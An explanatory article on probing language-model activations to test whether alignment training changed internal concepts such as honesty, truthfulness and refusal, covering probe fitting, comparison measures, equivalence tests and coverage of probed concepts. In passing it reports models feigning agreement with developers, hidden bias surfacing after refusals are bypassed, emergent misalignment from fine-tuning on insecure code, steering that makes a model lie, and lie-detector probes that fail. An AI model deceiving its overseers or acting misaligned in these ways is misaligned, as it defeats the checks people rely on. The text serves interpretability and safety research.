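# Choosing Which Concepts to Probe When Testing Whether Alignment Training Changed a Model's Internals

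## How a probe reads a concept and how two models are compared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample responses; preference training, where it learns from judgements about which of two responses is better; and reinforcement learning, where outputs receive scores and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Alignment training is the part of post-training that developers use to shape a model's values and conduct, for instance to make it honest or have it refuse dangerous requests.

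Testers usually judge alignment training by prompting the model and grading its responses. Such tests cover only the prompts in them, and the same good response can have different causes. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models of the time whose training had concealed a bias without removing it. The models declined requests that invited social stereotypes, but still paired doctors with men and nurses with women once a user got around the refusal. Responses are also poor evidence about a model that feigns agreement with its developers' objectives, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites documented cases of this.

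The alternative is to examine what the model computes on the way to its answer. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Activations for text with the concept lie further along its direction than activations for text without it. A probe is a simple classifier or projection, usually linear, that reads a concept from activations. The vector it uses is called the concept direction.

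To find out whether alignment training changed a model internally, researchers compare concept directions, or the readings along them, before and after training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models in this way because most earlier work on post-training had looked only at outputs. The answer covers only the concepts the researchers chose to probe, and it depends on how their data defined each concept and which comparison they made.

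### Fitting an honesty probe

Linear classifiers on activations were already some years old in 2023, when Zou and colleagues named representation reading. They applied linear methods of this kind to safety-relevant concepts, such as honesty, morality and power-seeking, and described the procedure in three steps: design the texts, record the activations, and fit a linear model.

Building a dataset for honesty requires defining it first. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it takes to be true. By these definitions, a model that repeats a misconception it learned from its training text is honest but not truthful. A dataset of true and false sentences would yield a probe for truth, so for honesty they took true statements and presented each one twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be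 dishonest. Because the statement is identical in both cases, any difference between the two activations must come from the instruction.

Such close matching is harder for concepts that no instruction can switch on and off. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation from sentences in Project Gutenberg's free e-books. A language model used each sentence as a pattern for two new ones, one with the concept and one without. From "I want the girls to understand this", it wrote a boast about reaching a million followers for the version with ambition, and a remark that the followers need to see something for the version without. A separate classifier then relabelled every example, and the researchers kept only the pairs with opposite labels.

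A model with 32 layers computes 640 activations for a sentence of 20 tokens, so the next step is to choose a layer and token. For honesty, Zou and colleagues recorded the activation at each token of the response, reasoning that the model has to exercise honesty or dishonesty with every token it adds. For concepts such as truth, they used the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both the last token and the average over all tokens. To choose the layer, researchers commonly fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that best separates a reserved set of examples. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was close to 50% at the input, where the vector for the last token carries no context yet, and well above 50% in every later layer. Choosing the layer by accuracy can give poor results. For two of the published probes that von Klinski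 and colleagues rebuilt, it selected layers 4 and 5, very early in the network. They instead used layers 22 and 36, which they chose by performance on a separate set of deceptive role-play examples.

The simplest concept direction is the difference of means. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the honest examples and μ⁻ that of the dishonest ones. The direction is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and dividing d by its own length gives a vector w of length one. The probe's reading of a new activation x is the dot product w · x, and a natural cut-off is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. Logistic regression takes another route. It searches for weights w and an offset b such that the estimated probability of honesty, σ(w · x + b), fits the labels of all the training examples as well as possible, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. According to *Understanding Unreliability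 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this can separate the groups better where the line between their averages is not the best dividing direction. Zou and colleagues mostly used a relative of the difference of means: they subtracted paired activations from each other and took the main axis along which those differences vary.

These recipes give different vectors. In a model that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examines, the difference-of-means and classifier directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 across 28 layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both directions still separated the examples almost perfectly. A researcher who used one recipe before training and the other after would find a change even if training had not changed the model.

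The last step is to test the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Zou and colleagues report accuracy instead, and their honesty direction classified more than 90% of held-out examples correctly. Those examples contained an explicit instruction to be honest or dishonest, so they also tried the direction on scenarios that gave the model only a motive to lie. In one, a student with a D- has got rid of the teacher's gradebook and must say what grade it held. The dishonesty reading rose when the model proposed to claim a B+, but it also rose on phrases that merely discussed what a lie would achieve.

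### Why accuracy does not settle what a probe reads

A probe picks up whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the concept it is named after. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe detects that concept, and much of what researchers have learned since 2023 concerns this problem.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested published probes for truth, lies and deception, including a rebuilt version of the honesty probe from *Representation Engineering*. One test used simple problems with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer that broke the rule with a wrong answer that followed it. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the honesty probe had an AUROC of 0.069, so it nearly always ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. All but one of the other published probes also scored below chance, and the exception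 gave inverted readings on several of the other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that because a model trained to be honest treats a dishonest statement as a breach of instructions, a probe for dishonesty may also detect disobedience. This complicates before-and-after comparisons because post-training changes instruction-following a great deal, and a shift along an "honesty" direction could be a shift in obedience.

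Von Klinski and colleagues also gave models anti-factual personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe that reads the model's activation at its reply to "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of 0.901 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the persona. In that setup, the system prompt alone reveals the label. When both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, the score dropped to 0.328. This result depends partly on the definition of a lie. They count as a lie anything that contradicts what the model states as a default assistant, and judging honesty by the persona's beliefs would change the scores of some of the probes. The bracket test does not depend on this choice. A new probe whose training data included instructions to answer wrongly reached 0.976 with the shared persona prompt, so better data do help. Other confounds probably remain,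 since on another model the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known shortcuts and still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports the same failure in an ordinary contrast direction, which was meant to find correct answers but encoded "answer-ness" instead. The starkest demonstration comes from image recognition, though the procedure is not specific to images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without horses that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples, so it had no horses to learn from. Averaged over 148 concepts, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for standard probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the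 two kinds of direction was 0.62.

Researchers have several controls against this. One is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels or randomised inputs, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did. If accuracy stays high, the probe is flexible enough to learn the task by itself, and its success is little evidence about the model. Shuffling cannot expose a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels. A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt is more useful for detecting shortcuts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests on a set of prompts whose safe members contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from a different source, the text classifier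 scored 0.640 and the weakest probe 0.669, so the probes were partly detecting alarming wording.

Steering tests whether changing a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour. The researcher either adds a multiple of the direction, x + λd, or removes the component along it, x − (w · x)w. Zou and colleagues found that subtracting the honesty direction made a model misstate the world's highest mountain, and that adding it made the model answer correctly even when prompted to lie. They also compared ways of fitting a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's output little or not at all. The difference of means did best overall across reading, steering and removal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring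 difference-of-means directions: they are more causally involved in outputs.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) partly explains this for linear probes fitted without a penalty on large weights. These probes put most of their weight on directions along which activations barely vary, where it is easy to fit chance correlations with the label in a finite sample. Swapping the values along those directions between two inputs does not change the model's output as it would if the model relied on them.

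A successful steering experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the direction is correctly named. When a model is instructed to lie, steering along a direction for obedience would also change its answers, so such a change doesn't establish that the direction represents lying.

### Four measures for two models

Suppose a researcher has one model before and after training and runs the same texts through both versions, reading the same layer and token.

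Cosine similarity between the two concept directions measures whether they point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so an angle of 30° gives 0.87. A few activation coordinates have very large values and can dominate the result. Within one family of models, Tsatsos found raw cosines between 0.63 and 0.99, depending on the subset of prompts. Dividing both versions' coordinates by the base model's standard deviations gave stable results. A low cosine alone cannot show that training acted on the concept being probed, because training may have rotated other directions just as much. To check for this, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation (here, fine-tuning on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote) rotated most of them about as far as it rotated the direction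 for unsafe requests.

The separation ratio compares distances and ignores directions. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, define it as

‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ after training ÷ ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ before training.

A value below 1 means the two averages have moved closer together. The ratio does not measure how widely individual examples scatter around the averages, so if training doubled every activation, the ratio would be 2 even though the two groups overlapped as much as before.

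Refitting the probe on each version of the model shows whether a linear probe can still find the concept somewhere in the layer. This comparison dates back to the start of representation reading, when Zou and colleagues applied their method to the base and chat versions of a small Llama 2 model. They found that truth stayed easy to read through the later layers of the chat model, while accuracy often declined there in the base model. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the best probes for honest versus dishonest conditions had AUROCs between 0.725 and 0.838 on five models before fine-tuning and 0.162 to 0.275 higher afterward. The paper warns that this increase does not prove a stronger representation of honesty, since fine-tuning may leave other traces in the activations for the probe to use.

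A researcher fits a fixed probe on one version of the model and applies it unchanged to the other, so the measurement is the same for both. The probe's AUROC on the second version is easy to confuse with the readings themselves. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so it doesn't change if they all rise or fall together and stay in the same order.

### The four measures in two dimensions

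An example with two-dimensional activations shows how far these measures can disagree. Before training, the average activation is (2, 0) for honest text and (0, 0) for dishonest text. After training, the honest average is (0, 2) and the dishonest average is still (0, 0).

The concept direction was (2, 0) and is now (0, 2). Both vectors have length 2, so the separation ratio is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Their dot product is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. A refitted probe reads the second coordinate, where the honest average is 2 and the dishonest average is 0, the same values the old probe read on the old model. The fixed probe still reads the first coordinate, where both averages are now 0.

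If individual activations are normally distributed around each average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a gap of g between the average readings gives an AUROC of Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.92 for a gap of 2 and 0.50 for no gap. Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions here without either making an error. One who computed the ratio and the refitted probe would report that training left honesty unchanged, while one who computed the cosine and the fixed probe would report that it had changed completely.

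From the same starting point, training could instead halve the distance between the averages or move both averages three units along the old direction.

| What training does | Honest and dishonest averages afterwards | Cosine | Separation ratio | AUROC, refitted | AUROC, fixed | Average fixed readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2 and 0 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 2) and (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0 and 0 |
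| Halving | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 and 0 |
| Common shift | (5, 0) and (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5 and 3 |

The quarter turn changes how the model represents the concept, while the common shift changes how strongly the concept is active. After the shift, every text, honest or dishonest, produces an activation further along the same honesty direction. Alignment training might well aim at something like this shift, which shows up only in the fixed probe's readings. With the cut-off at the old midpoint of 1, the share of dishonest texts that the probe classifies as honest would rise from 16% to 98%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this pattern in probes that serve as safety filters. After a model update, refitting changed the AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer produced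 the false-alarm rate its designers had set.

Fixed readings are also ambiguous. For honest text, they drop from 2 to 0 after the quarter turn, but they would drop just as much if the direction had not changed and the concept was no longer active. The cosine and the refitted probe can distinguish these cases, which is a reason to report all four measures together.

Real rotations are usually less than a right angle, so the fixed probe keeps part of the gap. If the honest average turns by an angle θ, the gap along the old direction shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ. At 30° the gap is 1.73, and the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. Tsatsos measured rotations of 30.5° to 35.1° in four distilled models. By this rule, a fixed probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation a refitted one achieves. The fixed probes kept 88% to 98%, and their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 from the base model. Part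 of the rotation was probably in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, where changes do not affect its score.

Fixed probes can also fail outright. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model midway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The concept was still readable, since an affine map (a linear transformation plus an offset) restored the probes in all nine cases. The map was fitted without labels, on activations from the earlier and later versions of the model for the same inputs. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift.

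In a study of alignment training, such a repair can hide the change being studied, because the offset in the map can absorb a shift common to all the readings. A map fitted to the last row of the table would subtract the three units, return the readings to 2 and 0, and remove the only sign that honesty had become more active.

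## When "no change" means "not measured"

A statement that alignment training had no effect on a concept can mean four things. The researchers may never have fitted a probe for the concept. They may have fitted a probe that would have given the same result whatever training did. The probe may have worked, but they may have tested it on too few examples to tell a change from chance. Or the data may show that any change is smaller than a stated amount, which is the only one of the four cases that gives evidence that the concept stayed the same.

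| Situation | What the researchers know | What would take them further |
|---|---|---|
| Untested concept | Nothing direct about this concept | A probe for it |
| Insensitive measurement | Nothing, since the result would have been the same either way | A positive control: a known difference that the measurement registers |
| Inconclusive result | A range of possible changes that includes both zero and changes large enough to matter | More independent data, planned from the minimum detectable effect |
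| Bounded absence | Any change is smaller than a stated margin, on one measure and one sample | Other measures, other samples or a narrower margin |

*Before the Choice* (2026) tested a probe meant to find what a language model represents before it makes a choice. The probe was right about both members of a pair in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% (1 in 36) expected from guessing. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the probe missing a criterion set in advance, and adds that the information may still exist in some other representation.

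### Could the measurement have registered a change?

A positive control is a case where the researcher already knows there is something to find. If a measurement fails to detect it, that measurement cannot show that anything else is absent.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a control that failed. The study tested whether the direction for refusal in an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, lies inside a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions for moral content. Each direction's score was the share of its length that falls inside the subspace. At the chat marker just before the model's reply, a score had to exceed 0.557 to stand out from random directions. Moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson had left out of the subspace should have scored high, but they reached only 0.40 to 0.47. A low score for refusal at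 that token would have looked like evidence that refusal is independent of morality, but the measure had failed to detect even these moral directions there.

The control failed at that marker because activations there vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, although each activation has thousands of entries. A three-dimensional subspace therefore captures roughly √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of the length of a typical random direction, which leaves little room for a meaningful direction to score higher. The control worked over the words of the request, where activations in the same layer vary along 40 or more dimensions.

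The choice of token also affects before-and-after comparisons. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. In three model families, the similarity between activations before and after post-training was 0.97 to 0.999 for the text itself, but ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the answer forms. Laubrock also swapped layer 16 activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Swapping the activations for the text had no effect, while swapping those for the question after it transferred the whole difference in how well the two versions judged authorship. A researcher who read only the text tokens at that layer would have missed the change. The similarity score is also biased upward with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, and Laubrock warns that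 values near 1 are poor evidence that two sets of activations are the same.

Probes can also score too high before post-training to show any improvement after it. On statements with and without negation, Laubrock's probes for truth had perfect or near-perfect scores in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. The probe scores show that the base models already represented the truth of the statements, but not whether post-training made that representation clearer.

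A refitted probe may also succeed because its task is easy for almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests for this by fitting the same probes to 100 copies of a model with random weights. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of place names from a small language model did only slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones. If a probe does equally well on random weights, an unchanged score after alignment training is very weak evidence about what the training did.

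The most relevant control for a before-and-after study is a copy of the model in which the researcher has deliberately changed the concept. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this kind of control to study whether models can report that someone has altered their activations. Eight open-weight models could not, with a pooled AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to make this report, and the same test then classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, so the other models' failure was not due to a fault in the test. However, a measurement that passes such a control by detecting a very large difference may still miss a small one.

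### The smallest change a study could find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For an estimate with roughly normal error and the usual 5% significance test, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. If the estimated change in AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, the study will usually detect a true change of 0.056 but often miss one of 0.03. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many independent examples.

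Even at that size, one study in five will find nothing significant. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher who wants a non-significant result can nearly always get one by making the sample small enough.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, applied this kind of planning to probes. They repeatedly drew portions of the test data to estimate how often a comparison of two probes would reach significance, and aimed for at least 80%. If a pilot study found a very small difference, such as half a percentage point, they suggested that researchers might return to the hypothesis of no difference, and proposed repeated pilots to gain confidence in it. To conclude that there is no difference, researchers still have to set a margin below which they treat a difference as negligible.

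The result also depends on what counts as an independent observation. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) compares ways of training a detector of faked videos, with three training runs per method. Its minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale if each video counts as an observation, but 1.5 points if each training run does. Similarly, in alignment training, ten thousand test prompts can measure the change in one trained model very precisely, but not how much that change would vary if developers repeated the training.

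More data does not always resolve an inconclusive result. For one comparison in a Llama model, Reblitz-Richardson had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9 and calculated from saved results that no feasible sample would narrow it enough. The measurement was insensitive because the model already refused between 83% and 100% of the test requests, which left its refusal readings almost no room to change.

Small counts can instead make an estimate look very precise. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, inserting exculpatory reasoning led a model to drop its refusal in none of seven cases. Resampling those seven cases gives zero every time, so the resulting interval has zero width. The rule of three is a better guide. If something happens in none of n trials, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, which is 43% here. With a graded series of stronger insertions, the model complied in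 six of ten cases.

### Showing that a change is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that the change is zero. In an equivalence test, the hypothesis to reject is that the change is at least as large as a margin Δ in either direction. Researchers reject it by showing, with two one-sided tests, that the change is above −Δ and below +Δ. If each test uses a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

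Suppose researchers agree in advance that a change of less than 0.05 in AUROC is too small to matter. They compare the same probe before and after training and might obtain any of these intervals:

| 90% interval for the change | Conclusion at a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.04 | Bounded absence: any change is smaller than the margin |
| −0.08 to 0.10 | Inconclusive: a sizeable loss, a sizeable gain and no change all remain possible |
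| 0.01 to 0.04 | A change, but one smaller than the margin |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | A change larger than the margin |

The intervals from −0.02 to 0.04 and from −0.08 to 0.10 have the same midpoint, 0.01, and both include zero, so an ordinary test would call both results non-significant. An equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Narrowing the second interval to the width of the first would take about nine times as many independent examples. In *REACT to NHST*, Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023) give a rule with three outcomes for interpreting such intervals. Researchers accept that an effect is negligible if the whole interval lies within the margin, reject that claim if the whole interval lies beyond it, and otherwise remain undecided.

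The distinction makes a large difference in practice. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 null results in cancer biology that another team had tried to replicate. The replication project had counted 11 of them as successes because they were non-significant both times. Only 4 of the 15 passed an equivalence test, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. Reaching 11 would have required a margin of more than 2 standard deviations.

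The conclusion then depends on the margin. Izbicki and colleagues suggest several ways to set it, such as using earlier studies of a similar effect or, in medicine, the smallest improvement that patients notice. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which tests whether linear and non-linear probes perform equally well across ten models, uses a margin of 0.03, twice the variation in performance among the best three layers (0.015). Such a margin reflects ordinary variation in the measurement and may have little to do with practical importance. A better margin for alignment training would be based on the smallest shift in a probe's readings that accompanies a noticeable change in the model's behavior. Steering experiments could help estimate that shift.

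A bound also applies only to the measure tested. After the common shift described earlier, every reading would be higher, but an equivalence test on AUROC would still pass. In a real case, Ferrara found that over 11,216 paired trials, the models' ability to report altered activations was less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC above guessing, an unusually tight bound. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

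### The persona-subspace study and its lost bound

In 2025 researchers discovered that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevents the effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked whether the fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

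Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, differences in the model's activations reflected what it had been told about the writer. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf collected these differences from 12 prompts and 24 layers and kept the four main directions. The four domains' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times the overlap expected of random subspaces.

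Intervening on this persona structure greatly changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning, none of 2,100 answers were. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning taught, so it did not selectively prevent broad misalignment.

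The study tries to establish a bounded absence for a different intervention, editing a model's weights. Nadaf wanted to know whether this could remove a disposition to be misaligned without equally damaging the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf took a direction that separates "misaligned assistant" prompts from "aligned assistant" prompts, removed the part it shares with quoting a villain, and edited six weight matrices in the original model so that they could no longer write along the remaining direction.

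The paper calls its test items probes, but they are prompts with fixed answers, not classifiers on activations. On 195 items, Nadaf measured how much more probable the model found a misaligned answer than an aligned one, as a difference of log-probabilities. Another 120 items measured the ability to portray bad characters. The outcome was selectivity:

selectivity = average drop in misalignment − average drop in portrayal.

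A useful edit would have clearly positive selectivity. The drops were 0.233 and 0.460, so selectivity (the first drop minus the second) was −0.227, with a 95% interval from −0.838 to 0.347.

Nadaf decided beforehand to treat selectivity within 0.4 standard deviations of zero as uninteresting, and required the 95% interval to fit inside this band, which is stricter than using the usual 90% interval. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335, also below 0.4. In the positive controls, removing the whole "misaligned assistant" direction lowered the misalignment score by 0.424, and removing the main direction for portraying villains lowered the portrayal score by 0.799. On these numbers, the result qualifies as a bounded absence.

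But the 195 items came from only 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative aligned answers, and the 120 portrayal items were 24 items in five framings each. Items from the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, so their results tend to be correlated. Treating them as independent barely changes the estimate but makes the interval too narrow. If the extra items added no information, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.335 by a factor of √(195/75), to about 0.54. That is a rough upper figure for the misalignment items alone, but Nadaf's own recalculation, which counted each prompt once, also gave a larger minimum detectable effect, above 0.4. In that recalculation, selectivity was −0.30 and the interval extended beyond the band.

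Nadaf therefore withdrew the bound and describes the result as "an absence, not a bounded absence". Even that wording overstates the result, because an interval that includes both zero and effects outside the band is inconclusive. A results table in the appendix still presents the calculation with 195 items as an equivalence result. In either version, the finding concerns an edit to one model's weights, so it places no limit on what alignment training changed.

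The study also sets an equivalence band for an experiment that spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than merging four separately trained models did (interval 9.3 to 16.0). The band was ±47.3, or 40% of the average effect of training on a single domain. Nadaf does not claim equivalence, calling the interval too wide for the band given how few training runs there were. But the printed interval fits inside the band and excludes zero, so by the study's own margin the effect is reliable but too small to matter.

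An appendix to the paper lists 13 measurements that Nadaf did not make and treats each missing value as undefined, not zero. One is a search for the persona subspace in a model that has not yet had alignment training. Without that comparison, we don't know whether pretraining or alignment training created the subspace.

### How often seven probes miss every change

Suppose that 40 concepts are relevant to a model's values and conduct, that training changed 4 of them, and that researchers probe 7 chosen at random. They miss every change if all four changed concepts fall among the 33 they did not probe. The first does so with probability 33/40. Given that, the second does so with probability 32/39, and so on:

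(33 × 32 × 31 × 30) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 982,080 ÷ 2,193,360 ≈ 0.45.

Suppose alignment training changed four of 40 concepts, and researchers probed seven of the 40 at random. Even with flawless probes, they would find no change in 45% of such studies. On average they would find 0.7 of the four changes, and they would find all four in about one study in 2,600. If each probe had only an 80% chance of detecting a change in its concept, they would find nothing in 54% of studies. With flawless probes, they would have to test 21 of the 40 concepts to bring the share of studies that find nothing below 5%.

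If seven concepts chosen at random from the 40 show no change, as many as 12 of the 40 could have changed, and a sample of seven would still miss all of them more than 5% of the time. This holds even if each of the seven results is a well-supported bounded absence, because tight bounds on the probed concepts don't reduce the uncertainty about the other 33.

The example is artificial because nobody has a complete list of relevant concepts, and the concepts on any list overlap. Overlap improves coverage. An "honesty" probe that partly measures obedience, as some published ones appear to, might detect a change in obedience. The researchers would then mistake it for a change in honesty.

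### Why researchers' choices are not random

Researchers often choose concepts based on the purpose of the training, such as refusal when developers trained a model to refuse dangerous requests. These concepts are more likely to have changed than others, so the share of probed concepts that changed will overstate how widely training affected the model. This choice also leaves side effects unexamined, which favours the conclusion that training did only what its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, probes for secure and insecure programming would cover the subject of the training data but miss the change in persona. Laubrock's study found a milder side effect that developers are unlikely to have intended: in all six model families, post-training made the models' answers worse on average at telling AI-written from human-written text. Control concepts are a partial remedy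 because they give researchers some chance of detecting side effects.

Other researchers start from behaviour and probe whatever seems to explain a difference in the model's responses. This makes internal changes look more closely tied to behaviour than they are, because nobody looks for changes that have no visible effect. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, misalignment rates in human-readable answers were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code in an educational setting, so they gave no sign that insecure code was worse. Yet the first training step on insecure code pushed the model's preferences further towards misaligned answers. Nadaf also acknowledges that the behavioural test items contain a prior notion of what misalignment looks like. Starting from behaviour can also lead to a null result, as with the negated statements, where post-training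 corrected the answers of models that already represented the truth.

Researchers can also choose concepts based on a theory of what training does. This biases the results towards the theory, because a positive result counts as support while rival explanations remain unprobed. For example, Nadaf's persona subspaces would have looked very distinctive if they had been compared only with random subspaces. But Nadaf also tested writing style, whose subspaces overlapped across domains even more than the persona subspaces did (0.801 compared with 0.513). Separating the two required a further test, which placed about 82% of the shared persona structure outside the style structure. If the theory leads researchers to probe the wrong concept, they find nothing and may conclude that training changed little when it changed something else.

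Finally, some concepts are easier to measure than others. Short factual statements are clearly true or false, and matched examples of them are much easier to write than matched examples of a model feigning agreement with its developers. Base models often already represent the easier concepts well, so probes for them start close to a perfect score and have little room to improve. Choosing concepts for convenience therefore tends to make models look more stable than they are.

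Researchers can reduce these biases by listing candidate concepts before looking at any results and drawing some of the probed concepts from that list at random. For the randomly drawn concepts, the coverage calculation then gives a real probability of missing a change, but only among concepts on the list.

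## Truthfulness and refusal in Llama and Mistral models

An April 2025 study by Du and colleagues applied similar methods to truthfulness and refusal. It found that post-training barely changed the truthfulness direction but greatly changed the refusal direction. The study also examined where models store factual knowledge and whether one group of neurons accounts for changes in their confidence.

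The main comparison used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's Instruct version, which also went through preference training. Du and colleagues repeated the knowledge and truthfulness tests on Mistral-7B, and the refusal tests on a Qwen model and a Gemma model. An appendix adds an older Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

### A truthfulness direction that carries over

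The truthfulness data consisted of short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China." Other datasets covered Spanish vocabulary, inventors' home countries, classes of animals, chemical symbols and general science. For each version of a model, Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between the mean last-token activations for true and false statements. They used layer 12 in all three Llama models and layer 13 in Mistral. In Llama, the directions from the base, fine-tuned and Instruct models had high cosine similarities on both datasets they compared.

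They also tested whether the directions transfer between the base and post-trained models. Forward transfer applies a direction from the base model to the post-trained model, and backward transfer does the reverse. Either way, the direction can serve as a fixed probe for reading activations or be used to steer the model.

To test how well the probes read truthfulness, Du and colleagues fitted each one on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. On the Instruct model's activations for statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a probe fitted on the Instruct model. Across all six datasets and both post-trained Llamas, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better than the refitted one. The 2.3-point loss amounts to about four of 164 statements about animals.

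These comparisons between two probes on the same activations don't show how the base probe's accuracy changed between models. It classified 81.1% of the city statements correctly on the base model's activations and almost 15 points more on the Instruct model's. In Mistral, the base probe gained 9 points on chemical symbols. The base probe's direction still distinguished true from false statements after post-training, but the statements' positions along it had changed. Either true and false statements had moved further apart, or they had moved relative to the probe's cut-off.

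For steering, the model had to label statements TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers added or subtracted the direction to flip its answer. Let P be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For a false statement, the effect of steering is

(P after steering − P before) ÷ (1 − P before),

which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the model becomes certain that the statement is true. A model that goes from −0.80 to 0.82 has an effect of 1.62 ÷ 1.80 = 0.90. On city statements, the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88 and the base model's direction 0.90. The difference was never more than 0.04 on any dataset, in Llama or in Mistral.

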